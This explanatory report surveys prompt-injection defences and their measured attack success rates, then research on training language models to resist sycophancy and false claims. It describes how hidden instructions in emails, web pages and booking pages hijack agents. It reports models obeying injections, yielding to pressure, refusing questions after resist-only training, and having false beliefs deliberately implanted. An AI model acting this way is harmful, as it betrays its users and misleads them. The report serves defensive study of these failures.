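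The comparison with SecAlign on gpt-oss-20b suggests that the training examples weren't the main obstacle. Both defences used the same ones, but the gates restricted what the model could learn from them. The SecAlign version of Llama often answered a worked example in the prompt instead of the question. Adding one worked example cut its score on one maths test from 92.2% to 2.0%, while the version with gates still scored 93.2%. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training data might fix SecAlign's problem.

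ASIDE did badly in these agent tests, even though three of its developers worked on the study. The versions built on gpt-oss-20b could no longer use tools properly, and completed about 10% of tasks on one agent benchmark and almost none on three others. They still answered single questions about as well as the original model. Fine-tuning the whole model on short, single-turn examples may have caused the damage, so the results aren't clear evidence against rotation itself.

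The gates also made both models worse at some tasks. On most agent benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B completed about as many tasks with the gates as without, but on one its completion rate fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. When asked to summarise emails and flag any hidden instructions, gpt-oss-20b flagged 11% of those instructions without the gates and 3% with the gates. Most gates turn attention away from untrusted text, but a minority turn attention towards it. With only that minority switched on, gpt-oss-20b flagged 28%.

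## How far has training reduced obedience to hidden instructions?

Attention gates and rotated embeddings are still research designs. Developers of commercial assistants rely mainly on training, with further safeguards around the model, and the gains have been large. On one demanding recent test, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic followed hidden instructions in 2–10% of cases, while several models from earlier in 2026 followed them in at least a third. But the failure rate depends heavily on the attacker, the task and the number of attempts, and the same model can fail in 0% of cases on one test and 10% on another.

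### What defensive training does

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts to a stranger. The developer trains the model on an example in which the response summarises the email and forwards nothing. After thousands of such examples, the model should do the user's task and treat any instructions in the email as part of the text it is summarising.

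OpenAI applied this idea to GPT-3.5 in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The hierarchy ranks system text above the user's messages, and both above web pages and tool results. The model learned to answer as if it had never seen any instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranking one, but to follow compatible instructions, such as a user's request that a shop's assistant reply in Spanish. The researchers trained it to ignore every instruction on a web page. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some kinds left out of the training examples.

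*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined similar training with reserved markers. The software puts the request and the data in separately marked sections and deletes any imitation markers from the data. Some training examples have an extra instruction in the data section, and the correct response answers only the real request. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) instead uses preference pairs in which the rejected response obeys the injected instruction. Shilov and colleagues later compared this defence with their attention gates.

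The rejected response matters because it gives training a reason to keep pushing the two apart. Take a simplified case in which a model can only do the user's task or obey the injection, and starts at 50% for each. Imitation training has a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct response. DPO, the method SecAlign uses, has a different one:

penalty = −ln σ(β × change in log odds)

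Here σ is the logistic function, the log odds compare the chosen response with the rejected one, and β is often about 0.1. Both penalties start at 0.69. Once the model does the user's task 95% of the time, the imitation penalty has fallen to 0.05, but the DPO penalty only to 0.56. Making obedience to the injection even rarer can therefore still lower the DPO penalty a lot, but can barely lower the imitation penalty.

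Both methods cut the success rate of simple handwritten attacks to around zero. Attacks optimised using the model's weights were harder to stop, but SecAlign kept their success rate below 15%.

Developers now use other models to generate the attacks they use in training. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searched for injections that worked on Gemini. The company then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. In 2026, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red, found that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to it, and used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

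### Why fixed tests overstate safety

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines an adaptive attacker as one who can submit many queries and use the responses to improve the next attempt. Someone planning to steal data through a widely used assistant can do this by practising on their own account first.

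In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human competitors, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Shilov and colleagues' best adaptive attacker also beat SecAlign more than 80% of the time.

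Fixed tests also go out of date, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks are old. OpenAI reports that its latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests can no longer show improvement. A high success rate is still strong evidence of a problem. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 33% of the time on AgentDojo, a 2024 public benchmark in which an agent handles everyday tasks such as email and banking.

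Developers have not always reported results for attacks that adapt to a model's defenses. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a single section on prompt injection, which covered tests of known attacks on the model's connectors to other services. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, released a month later, gave separate results with and without safeguards, and for individual attempts and whole scenarios.

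Google, like OpenAI and the NCSC, doesn't expect to fix prompt injection permanently. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it isn't a problem one solves and moves on from.

### Recognising an attack or recognising authority

A model can pass a test of familiar prompt injections in two ways. It can learn to recognise signs of an attack, such as a sudden change of subject or a claim that the user's task is already complete. Or it can learn that a web page has no authority to give it orders, whatever their wording. A model that has learned only the signs will probably obey a polite instruction that seems to belong on the page. It might also refuse a harmless request from its own user because the wording resembles an attack.

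Ordinary defensive training may not distinguish between a model that checks where an instruction comes from and one that only recognizes the style of an attack. If all the hidden instructions in the training data read like attacks, a model can get every example right by judging their style. A developer could prevent this by putting the same sentence in the user's message half the time, where the model should follow it, and in a web page the other half, where it should not. Judging by the wording alone would then be right only 50% of the time. Examples like these are probably important because style strongly affects who a model thinks is speaking.

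An experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH suggests that training on more attacks does not by itself solve this. Zorz (2026) describes the experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*. The researchers ran two automated attackers against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

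The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its most effective attacker hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The difference could be chance, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried.

The researchers think the attackers were partly responsible, because each tended to reuse a trick once it worked. Both had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model would then have trained on thousands of versions of a few attacks. This fits the idea that it learned to recognise particular attacks rather than to judge authority, though the experiment did not measure what the model had learned.

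PIPETTE rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. After this training, standard attacks on two small models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo. But attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks in three models. Testing only with standard attacks would have made the training look close to a complete solution.

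Checking that an action fits the user's request doesn't establish who asked for the action. An attacker who controls a hotel's booking page could request a payment to their own account and present it as part of the booking. The payment could pass the agent's check even though the user never agreed to pay that account.

### One attempt or two hundred?

Attackers can usually try again by sending another email or planting text on another page. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, since an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

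Real attempts aren't independent, however. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and without outside safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. The observed rate after 200 was 78.6%. Some scenarios must have needed only a few attempts, while in about a fifth all 200 failed.

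The task mattered even more. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. In a public challenge that Willison (2026) describes, people emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. Willison takes this as a sign that the labs' training is making injections much harder.

If those 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But many were probably poor or near-copies. The agent also had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, so it didn't have to work out for itself which requests were illegitimate. The result is good evidence that a casual attacker would fail against this setup, but it doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would do in a browser, where its job includes acting on what it finds.

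### What the latest models do

Developers have since reported much better results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, including those from a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) gives a figure for Claude Fable 5 from the model's system card, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August.

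| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | After 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | After 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red posing as the user | Per attempt | 0.05% |
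| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions in content the agent reads | Per attempt | 3.77% |

Progress was quick. Opus 4.8, released in May, had scored 5.5% on the Gray Swan test and 2.09% on the coding test. But attacks that succeeded in none of 129 scenarios could still succeed in about 2% of similar ones, and an attacker may find scenarios unlike these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise notes that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

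GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% should be read more cautiously, because OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train the model. The low rate shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker that uses different methods, as the Qwen experiment suggests. The 3.77% is also more relevant to prompt injection in the sense used here, because GPT-Red's direct attacks came from the user and not from a document.

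*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, compares newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. It adds attacks based on ones PromptArmor had found in real products to professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. An attack succeeds if it achieves a harmful goal, such as stealing data or installing ransomware. The test used five attempts per case, and the attacks appear to have been the same for every model. The table pairs an earlier and a later model from each of six developers, with margins of error of 2 to 7 percentage points.

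| Developer | Earlier model | Attack success | Later model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.6% | Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |

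The other Gemini 4 model, Argon, scored 4.3%. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is within the margin of error, so the test doesn't show which is safer.

PromptArmor looked for attacks that work on leading models, so its figures don't measure how often an ordinary malicious page would succeed, but they are a useful check on the developers' own tests. The attack success rate for Opus 5 was 0% in Anthropic's browser scenarios, 2.0% on Gray Swan's test and 10.0% on PromptArmor's. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 3.77% in OpenAI's tests and 33.3% in PromptArmor's. The tests differ in too many ways to say exactly why the rates differ, but long tasks with many files and tools give an attacker more places to hide an instruction and more actions that could look legitimate.

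### How much of the improvement comes from training?

Some published rates reflect safeguards outside the model, such as a separate program that scans for attacks. Anthropic has published results with these on and off, so readers can separate their effect from the model's own resistance. The figures below come from VentureBeat's two reports and from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models.

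| Model | Task | Counted by | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser, first test | Environment | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Browser, first test | Environment | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Browser, first test | Environment | 0.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, later test | Attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

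The 0.5% for Opus 4.8 reflects safeguards as well as training. The model itself obeyed nearly a third of the attacks, and the safeguards stopped most of those. The safeguards helped Opus 4.6 much less on screen control. Mythos Preview is better evidence of how well a model can resist attacks by itself, since it obeyed them in only one of 148 browser environments with the safeguards off.

That result didn't carry over to Anthropic's later browser test, where attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 5.9% of the time. The later figure is the share of single attempts that succeeded, which should be lower than the share of environments where any attempt worked. The new test was evidently harder, probably because the attacks had improved. Comparing figures from different system cards can hide or exaggerate progress, so the safest comparisons are between models in the same test.

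Ariel Fogel of the security project OWASP recommends limiting what a hijacked agent can do and stopping it quickly, because some attacks get past both the model and its safeguards (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Do more capable models resist better?

Early results suggested that larger, more capable models were easier to hijack. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one, the model had to repeat sentences without following any instructions they contained, and larger models were more likely to follow those instructions. The study that introduced AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's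 task. Weak models often failed to complete it even when they tried.

The most resistant models in PromptArmor's test are now among the most capable. In Anthropic's screen-control tests, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. But developers usually improve capabilities and defensive training together, so comparing generations can't separate their effects. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits new training techniques for that model's greater resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

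Comparisons between models released at about the same time give little sign that capability alone protects a model. Opus 4.6 was the larger and more capable of Anthropic's two 4.6 models, but it was easier to hijack than Sonnet 4.6, both in the browser and when controlling a screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 did slightly better on Gray Swan's test. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol failed slightly more often than the other two models in its family, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

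PromptArmor's results outside the leading labs show the same thing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was clearly easier to hijack than the older Kimi K3. Beam 1.0, an open model with 501 billion parameters, failed in 72.9% of cases, while Inkling 2 Small failed in 30.0%. DeepSeek's V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro failed at almost the same rate, 49.5% and 51.4%. Size alone does not predict how often these models fail.

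Longer reasoning made only a small difference too. On screen control, it lowered the success rate of a single attack from 20.0% to 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and from 14.4% to 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6, but didn't change the rate for Mythos Preview. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse in the browser when it reasoned first. Reasoning about a web page can help a model notice that an instruction is out of place, but it can also lead the model to justify following it.

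A more capable model should be better at judging whether an instruction on a page serves the user's purpose, if training has taught it to check. But capability also helps attackers. GPT-Red, the attacker to which OpenAI's earlier models were so vulnerable, is a language model, and Shilov and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to strengthen their attack on the attention gates. The success rate of attacks on a model may therefore rise next year even if the model doesn't change.

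## Can a model be trained to doubt false claims?

Training has made models much better at resisting hidden instructions, but false claims are a different problem. A model can learn that a web page has no authority to give it instructions, while the page's factual claims may well be true. Researchers can make a model more or less willing to accept claims. Teaching it to tell true claims from false ones is harder, and many tests can't measure whether training has done so because they contain only false claims. The best results come from training on both good and bad corrections, and they seem to depend on what the model already knows.

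### Training a model to believe its prompt

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief, for example that a test scenario is real. Training on Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents can produce such a belief, but each new set of claims requires another round. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to train a single model to believe any claim in its prompt.

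Researchers generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote documents as if each one were true. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document when given a system prompt that stated the document's false fact inside a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and asked the model questions that depended on them, such as how old Apple is.

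Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the false fact without attributing it to the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about facts the model had not trained on, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

The 0.09 excludes responses that attributed the false fact to the prompt, so it doesn't measure how often the original model went along with a false fact overall. For example, an answer that Apple was 31 years old "according to the provided facts" didn't count. In a related test with 80 facts, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of its responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. Training therefore changed how the model treated the claims as well as how often it used them.

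A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, instead learned mostly to follow the tag openly. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on new false facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt.

### Going along with a claim or believing it

A model can use a claim it internally represents as false, much as a student can answer a question that begins "Suppose the Earth were flat". To look for signs of this, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates the state of a middle layer into a ranked list of words. They counted how many of the top ten were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken".

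Just after the original model read a false fact in the tag, an average of 0.53 of the ten words were of this kind, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. In the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. The original model evidently registered the claim as false even though it sometimes went along with it. There was almost no sign that the trained model registered the claim as false.

That doesn't prove the trained model believed the claims. When the researchers put other false statements in the system prompt, the trained models still produced about 0.3 such words outside the tag, and almost none inside it. The tag may therefore suppress a check that the model can still perform. The original model produced 1.74 such words without the tag, so training also seems to have weakened the check outside the tag.

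The beliefs were weaker when a user challenged them. In one test, the user said that reliable sources contradicted the model and then claimed to have checked authoritative references. The original model maintained the false fact in 0.6% of these conversations and the trained model in 47%. Models trained on thousands of documents about a single fact maintained it more often.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate, and the model held on to the false fact in 55% of the conversations where it was challenged. But the researchers warn that training against their measure makes the measure harder to trust. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claims any more than before.

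Training a model to persuade others can also accidentally make it more likely to give in to persuasion. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, as a company might when building a sales or fundraising assistant. When other models then tried to talk it into giving up its money, it gave away 83.5%, up from 12.4%. The experiment measured how much money the model gave away, which isn't the same as whether it accepts false claims.

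### Training only to resist

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues tried to teach Google's Flan-PaLM models that a user's opinion doesn't affect whether a claim is true. They turned existing language datasets into true and false claims, then added a user who agreed or disagreed at random. In one example, the user is a linguistics professor who disagrees that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the correct response is still to agree with the claim.

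The researchers removed claims that a model couldn't judge when the opinion was left out. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, the correct responses look random to it, and it may learn to agree or disagree at random. Without this step, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training.

The effect carried over to new topics. On political and philosophical questions with no correct answer, the trained models repeated the user's view 4.7–10.0% less often. The training data contained no maths, but the larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed obviously wrong sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began agreeing with all of these users, perhaps because it had only been guessing which claims in its training data were true.

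The sums can't show whether the models got better at telling true claims from false ones, because every sum was wrong and a model that disagreed with all of them would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues considered testing correct sums, but found that the models couldn't reliably recognise these as correct even when no user gave an opinion. The training data did include true claims, which should have discouraged the models from disagreeing with everything, but it taught them to ignore the user completely, which is a mistake when the user knows something the model doesn't.

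Later work made the training more targeted. In 2024, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention heads they considered responsible for sycophancy, according to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026). Training only a few components might do less damage to a model's other abilities, but it doesn't ensure that the model will still accept good corrections. Ma and colleagues argue that research on sycophancy has largely overlooked this problem.

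Some recent training examples have the same weakness. In one from *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), someone disputes that the Golden State Warriors are from San Francisco, pointing out that the team began in Philadelphia and later changed its name to represent all of California. The model learns to reply that the argument relies on repetition and that it is keeping its answer, without addressing the history. A model trained on such examples could learn to keep any answer once it recognises an attempt to persuade it, however good the argument.

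### Training to resist and accept

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and where it should change its answer. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, some from a model told to resist persuasion and some from one told to accept it. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later in the debate, then used DPO to train models towards the higher-scoring replies.

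For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to accept. They then tested all of them on trivia conversations. Half of these challenged a correct answer with a wrong one, and the other half did the reverse. The table gives the results for the largest and smallest models.

| Model | Added training | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
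| Llama 3.1 70B | Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |

Balanced training made the 70B model better at both keeping correct answers and accepting corrections. If we count every wrong final answer as accepting a false claim, its discernment (d′) rose from 0.41 to 1.34, while its threshold moved only from −0.09 to 0.18. Mistral became better at keeping correct answers but slightly worse at accepting corrections, so its discernment and threshold both rose. Resist-only training mainly made Mistral less likely to change its answers, whether right or wrong. In some runs it made the 70B model refuse to answer questions, which probably explains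 why that model kept fewer correct answers than before.

The gains carried over to other questions and to longer attempts at persuasion. In a test where another model argued for false answers over several rounds, balanced training reduced the share that the 70B model adopted from 60.8% to 22.7%. The resist-only version adopted 15.1%, which looks better only because the test contained no correct arguments that it should have accepted. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to trivia answers, the original model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 40%, while the balanced version's stayed at 73%.

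Most of these tests measured only resistance. The best evidence that two-sided judgment carried over comes from discussions of commonsense questions between a 70B model and a weaker 8B one. With the original 70B model, the pair's accuracy after discussion was 5.3 percentage points lower when the 70B model went first, and so was the first to see the other's answer, than when it went second. Balanced training cut the difference between the two orders to 0.8 points.

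Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B decided when to switch answers. They could predict its choice 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. Knowing how confident the other speaker sounded, or whether the proposed answer was correct, barely improved the predictions.

Training had apparently taught the model to compare the two answers using its existing knowledge. This works well on trivia because a model can often recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce. It would help much less with a plausible lie about an obscure topic, where the false answer might seem more likely than the true one. The model could also behave this way without judging the quality of an argument or the reliability of its source.

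### Does training on both always work?

Ma and colleagues found less consistent results. When a model answered correctly, they pressured it by naming a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, they gave it evidence in the form of a reference note supporting the right answer. They used DPO to train four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist the pressure, accept the evidence, or do both.

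The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. In a good result, the model gives way less often and accepts evidence more often.

| Questions | Resist only: giving way | Resist only: accepting evidence | Both: giving way | Both: accepting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
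| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training on both behaviours helped with the first three kinds of question, though in claim-checking the model accepted evidence only slightly more often than before. On maths problems, however, it made the model give way more often. Across the four models and four kinds of question, this training improved both behaviours in nine of 16 cases. Qwen3-8B was the hardest to improve. It gave way only 17% of the time before training, and training it only to resist made it give way more often on all four kinds of question.

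Even the successes may overstate how much discernment improved. The reference notes always supported the correct answer, so a model could do well by trusting anything labelled as a note and ignoring anything presented as an opinion. That strategy would fail on a false claim stated confidently on a web page. To rule it out, the training and test data would need to include false notes and correct objections. The conversations also had only two turns, so they don't show whether the models would keep resisting over more turns.

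It is hard to train models to accept evidence without also giving way to pressure, partly because they use some of the same components for both. Ma and colleagues found that the attention heads and other components involved in the two behaviours overlap substantially. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

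Shapira and colleagues saw a similar pattern in commercial models that they couldn't alter internally. They gave each model false claims about questions it had answered correctly and an equal number of true claims about questions it had answered incorrectly. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's claim 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 therefore looks less sycophantic, but it also ignored most claims from trustworthy sources. Because these averages combine true and false claims, they show how readily each model changes its answer, but not which model is better at judging when it should.

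### Learning to weigh sources

A model could do better by giving more weight to reliable sources, but even explicit statements about reliability don't always have the right effect. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested a Gemma model and a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, each with a prediction from a source of stated accuracy. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and one that is never right rules out the option it names. Both models moved towards the named option in both cases. They also moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

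Asking a model to assess the reliability of its sources may not be enough to make it doubt false claims. In a small experiment reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b assessed how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

Further training can even make a model depend too much on a source's label. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) examines models that search for evidence and judge claims, with a reliability label attached to each source. When the researchers changed only the labels, Qwen3-8B changed its verdict more often after reinforcement learning than before, in all six settings tested. In the main setting, the rate of changed verdicts rose by a relative 44%, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

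An honest rating of a source is evidence about its claims, so a model that uses such a label isn't necessarily credulous. But here, the extra reliance on labels barely changed accuracy and gave more influence to anyone who could forge one. The researchers want labels to affect a model's confidence and whether it searches for more evidence, but not its verdict. The models' confidence and searching already responded this way in 49 of 50 comparisons, so they could read the labels. But training had also made their verdicts depend more on the labels.

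A fair test of whether a model has learned to weigh sources has to stop it from relying on how plausible each claim is. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this by having sources such as newspapers, governments and social media users make conflicting claims that are equally plausible. Combining this design with records of which sources had been right would show whether training improved the model's judgment of sources or only changed which sources it favours.

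### Warnings and rephrasing

Changing the prompt takes much less work than training. When Han and colleagues warned models in the system prompt that a document might be wrong, GPT-4o adopted 69% fewer false answers on one set of questions, but GPT-4o mini adopted only 20% fewer. Before the warning, GPT-4o had adopted about 44% of the false answers and GPT-4o mini about 75%, so GPT-4o mini still accepted most of them afterwards.

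Han and colleagues suggest that the warning barely affected the four open models because they follow system prompts less strictly than commercial ones. All the documents in the experiment argued for wrong answers, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o became better at spotting errors or just relied less on documents. Basta and colleagues tested a sceptical instruction with both true and false claims, and found that it mostly raised GPT-6 Luna's threshold for accepting them. Shapira and colleagues' prompts against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but also made models less likely to accept claims from reliable sources.

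Rephrasing the user's message can work better than a direct instruction. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each one into statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no sycophantic responses to the questions. They were more sycophantic when the user made a statement, and even more so when the user said "I believe" or "I am convinced".

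The researchers then had each statement turned back into a question before a model answered it. In one version, the answering model did the rewriting itself. In the other, a separate model did it, so the answering model never saw the original statement. Telling the model not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9. Rewriting cut them by a factor of about 2.6 when one model did both steps and by a factor of more than five when a separate model did the rewriting.

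The larger effect of the second version makes sense, because it hides the user's opinion from the model that answers. But Dubois and colleagues chose questions without clear answers, and had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score all the responses, including those the two models wrote themselves, for traits such as flattery and excessive agreement. So the results don't show whether rephrasing makes a model better at telling true claims from false ones.

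Rewriting can also remove useful evidence. If an engineer says that a bridge's bearings have failed, changing the claim to "Have the bearings failed?" omits that someone who may have inspected them thinks so. The method is therefore safest when the user's belief adds little information, as in a matter of taste or a question the model can check itself. Rewriting the user's message also does nothing about false claims in documents the model retrieves, unless the software rewrites those too.

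## Does a more sceptical model have to be less helpful?

If a model becomes more sceptical without getting better at judging claims, it will reject more true ones and become less helpful. Better judgement can help a model both accept fewer false claims and reject fewer true ones, and in some experiments it has. But several methods for making models more sceptical mainly raised their threshold for accepting claims, which makes the models less likely to accept corrections and recent news. A similar problem can arise when a user wants a model to follow instructions in a document.

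### What a stricter threshold costs

In Basta and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of true claims and 7% of false ones, which gives a discernment (d′) of 1.75. If discernment stays the same, a model that accepts fewer false claims must also accept fewer true ones. The table, calculated from the formula for d′, shows the size of this loss for a d′ of 1.75 and for a higher one.

| False claims accepted | True claims accepted, d′ = 1.75 | True claims accepted, d′ = 2.6 |
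|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 7% | 61% | 87% |
| 1% | 28% | 61% |

With Basta and colleagues' sceptical instruction, GPT-6 Luna accepted 1% of false claims and 32% of true ones, close to the 28% in the table. A model with a d′ of 2.6 could accept 61% of true claims while still accepting only 1% of false ones.

The best threshold depends on how much each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting a false claim, and R the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

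p > A / (A + R)

The right level of scepticism depends on the task. Suppose a model reads on a forum that two medicines are safe to take together. If wrongly accepting this does 4 units of harm and wrongly rejecting it does 1, the model should accept the claim only if its probability is above 80%. At 70%, accepting has an expected harm of 1.2 units and rejecting 0.7. In a pub quiz, where both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the model should accept a claim with a probability of 70%.

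A model can often check a claim before accepting or rejecting it, which takes time but can prevent both kinds of mistake. Suppose a completely reliable check carries a penalty of 0.2 in the medicine example. The model should then accept the claim without checking if it is more than 95% likely to be true, reject it without checking if it is less than 20% likely, and look it up otherwise.

### Lowering both errors

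In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed GPT-4o-mini on the persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. They drew these strategies from 214,646 fact-checked claims. The briefing also reminded the model that a claim isn't false just because it uses one of them. The model then rated how believable 280 claims were on a seven-point scale, answering as simulated American adults. The claims were about events after its training data ended, so it could seldom rely on memory.

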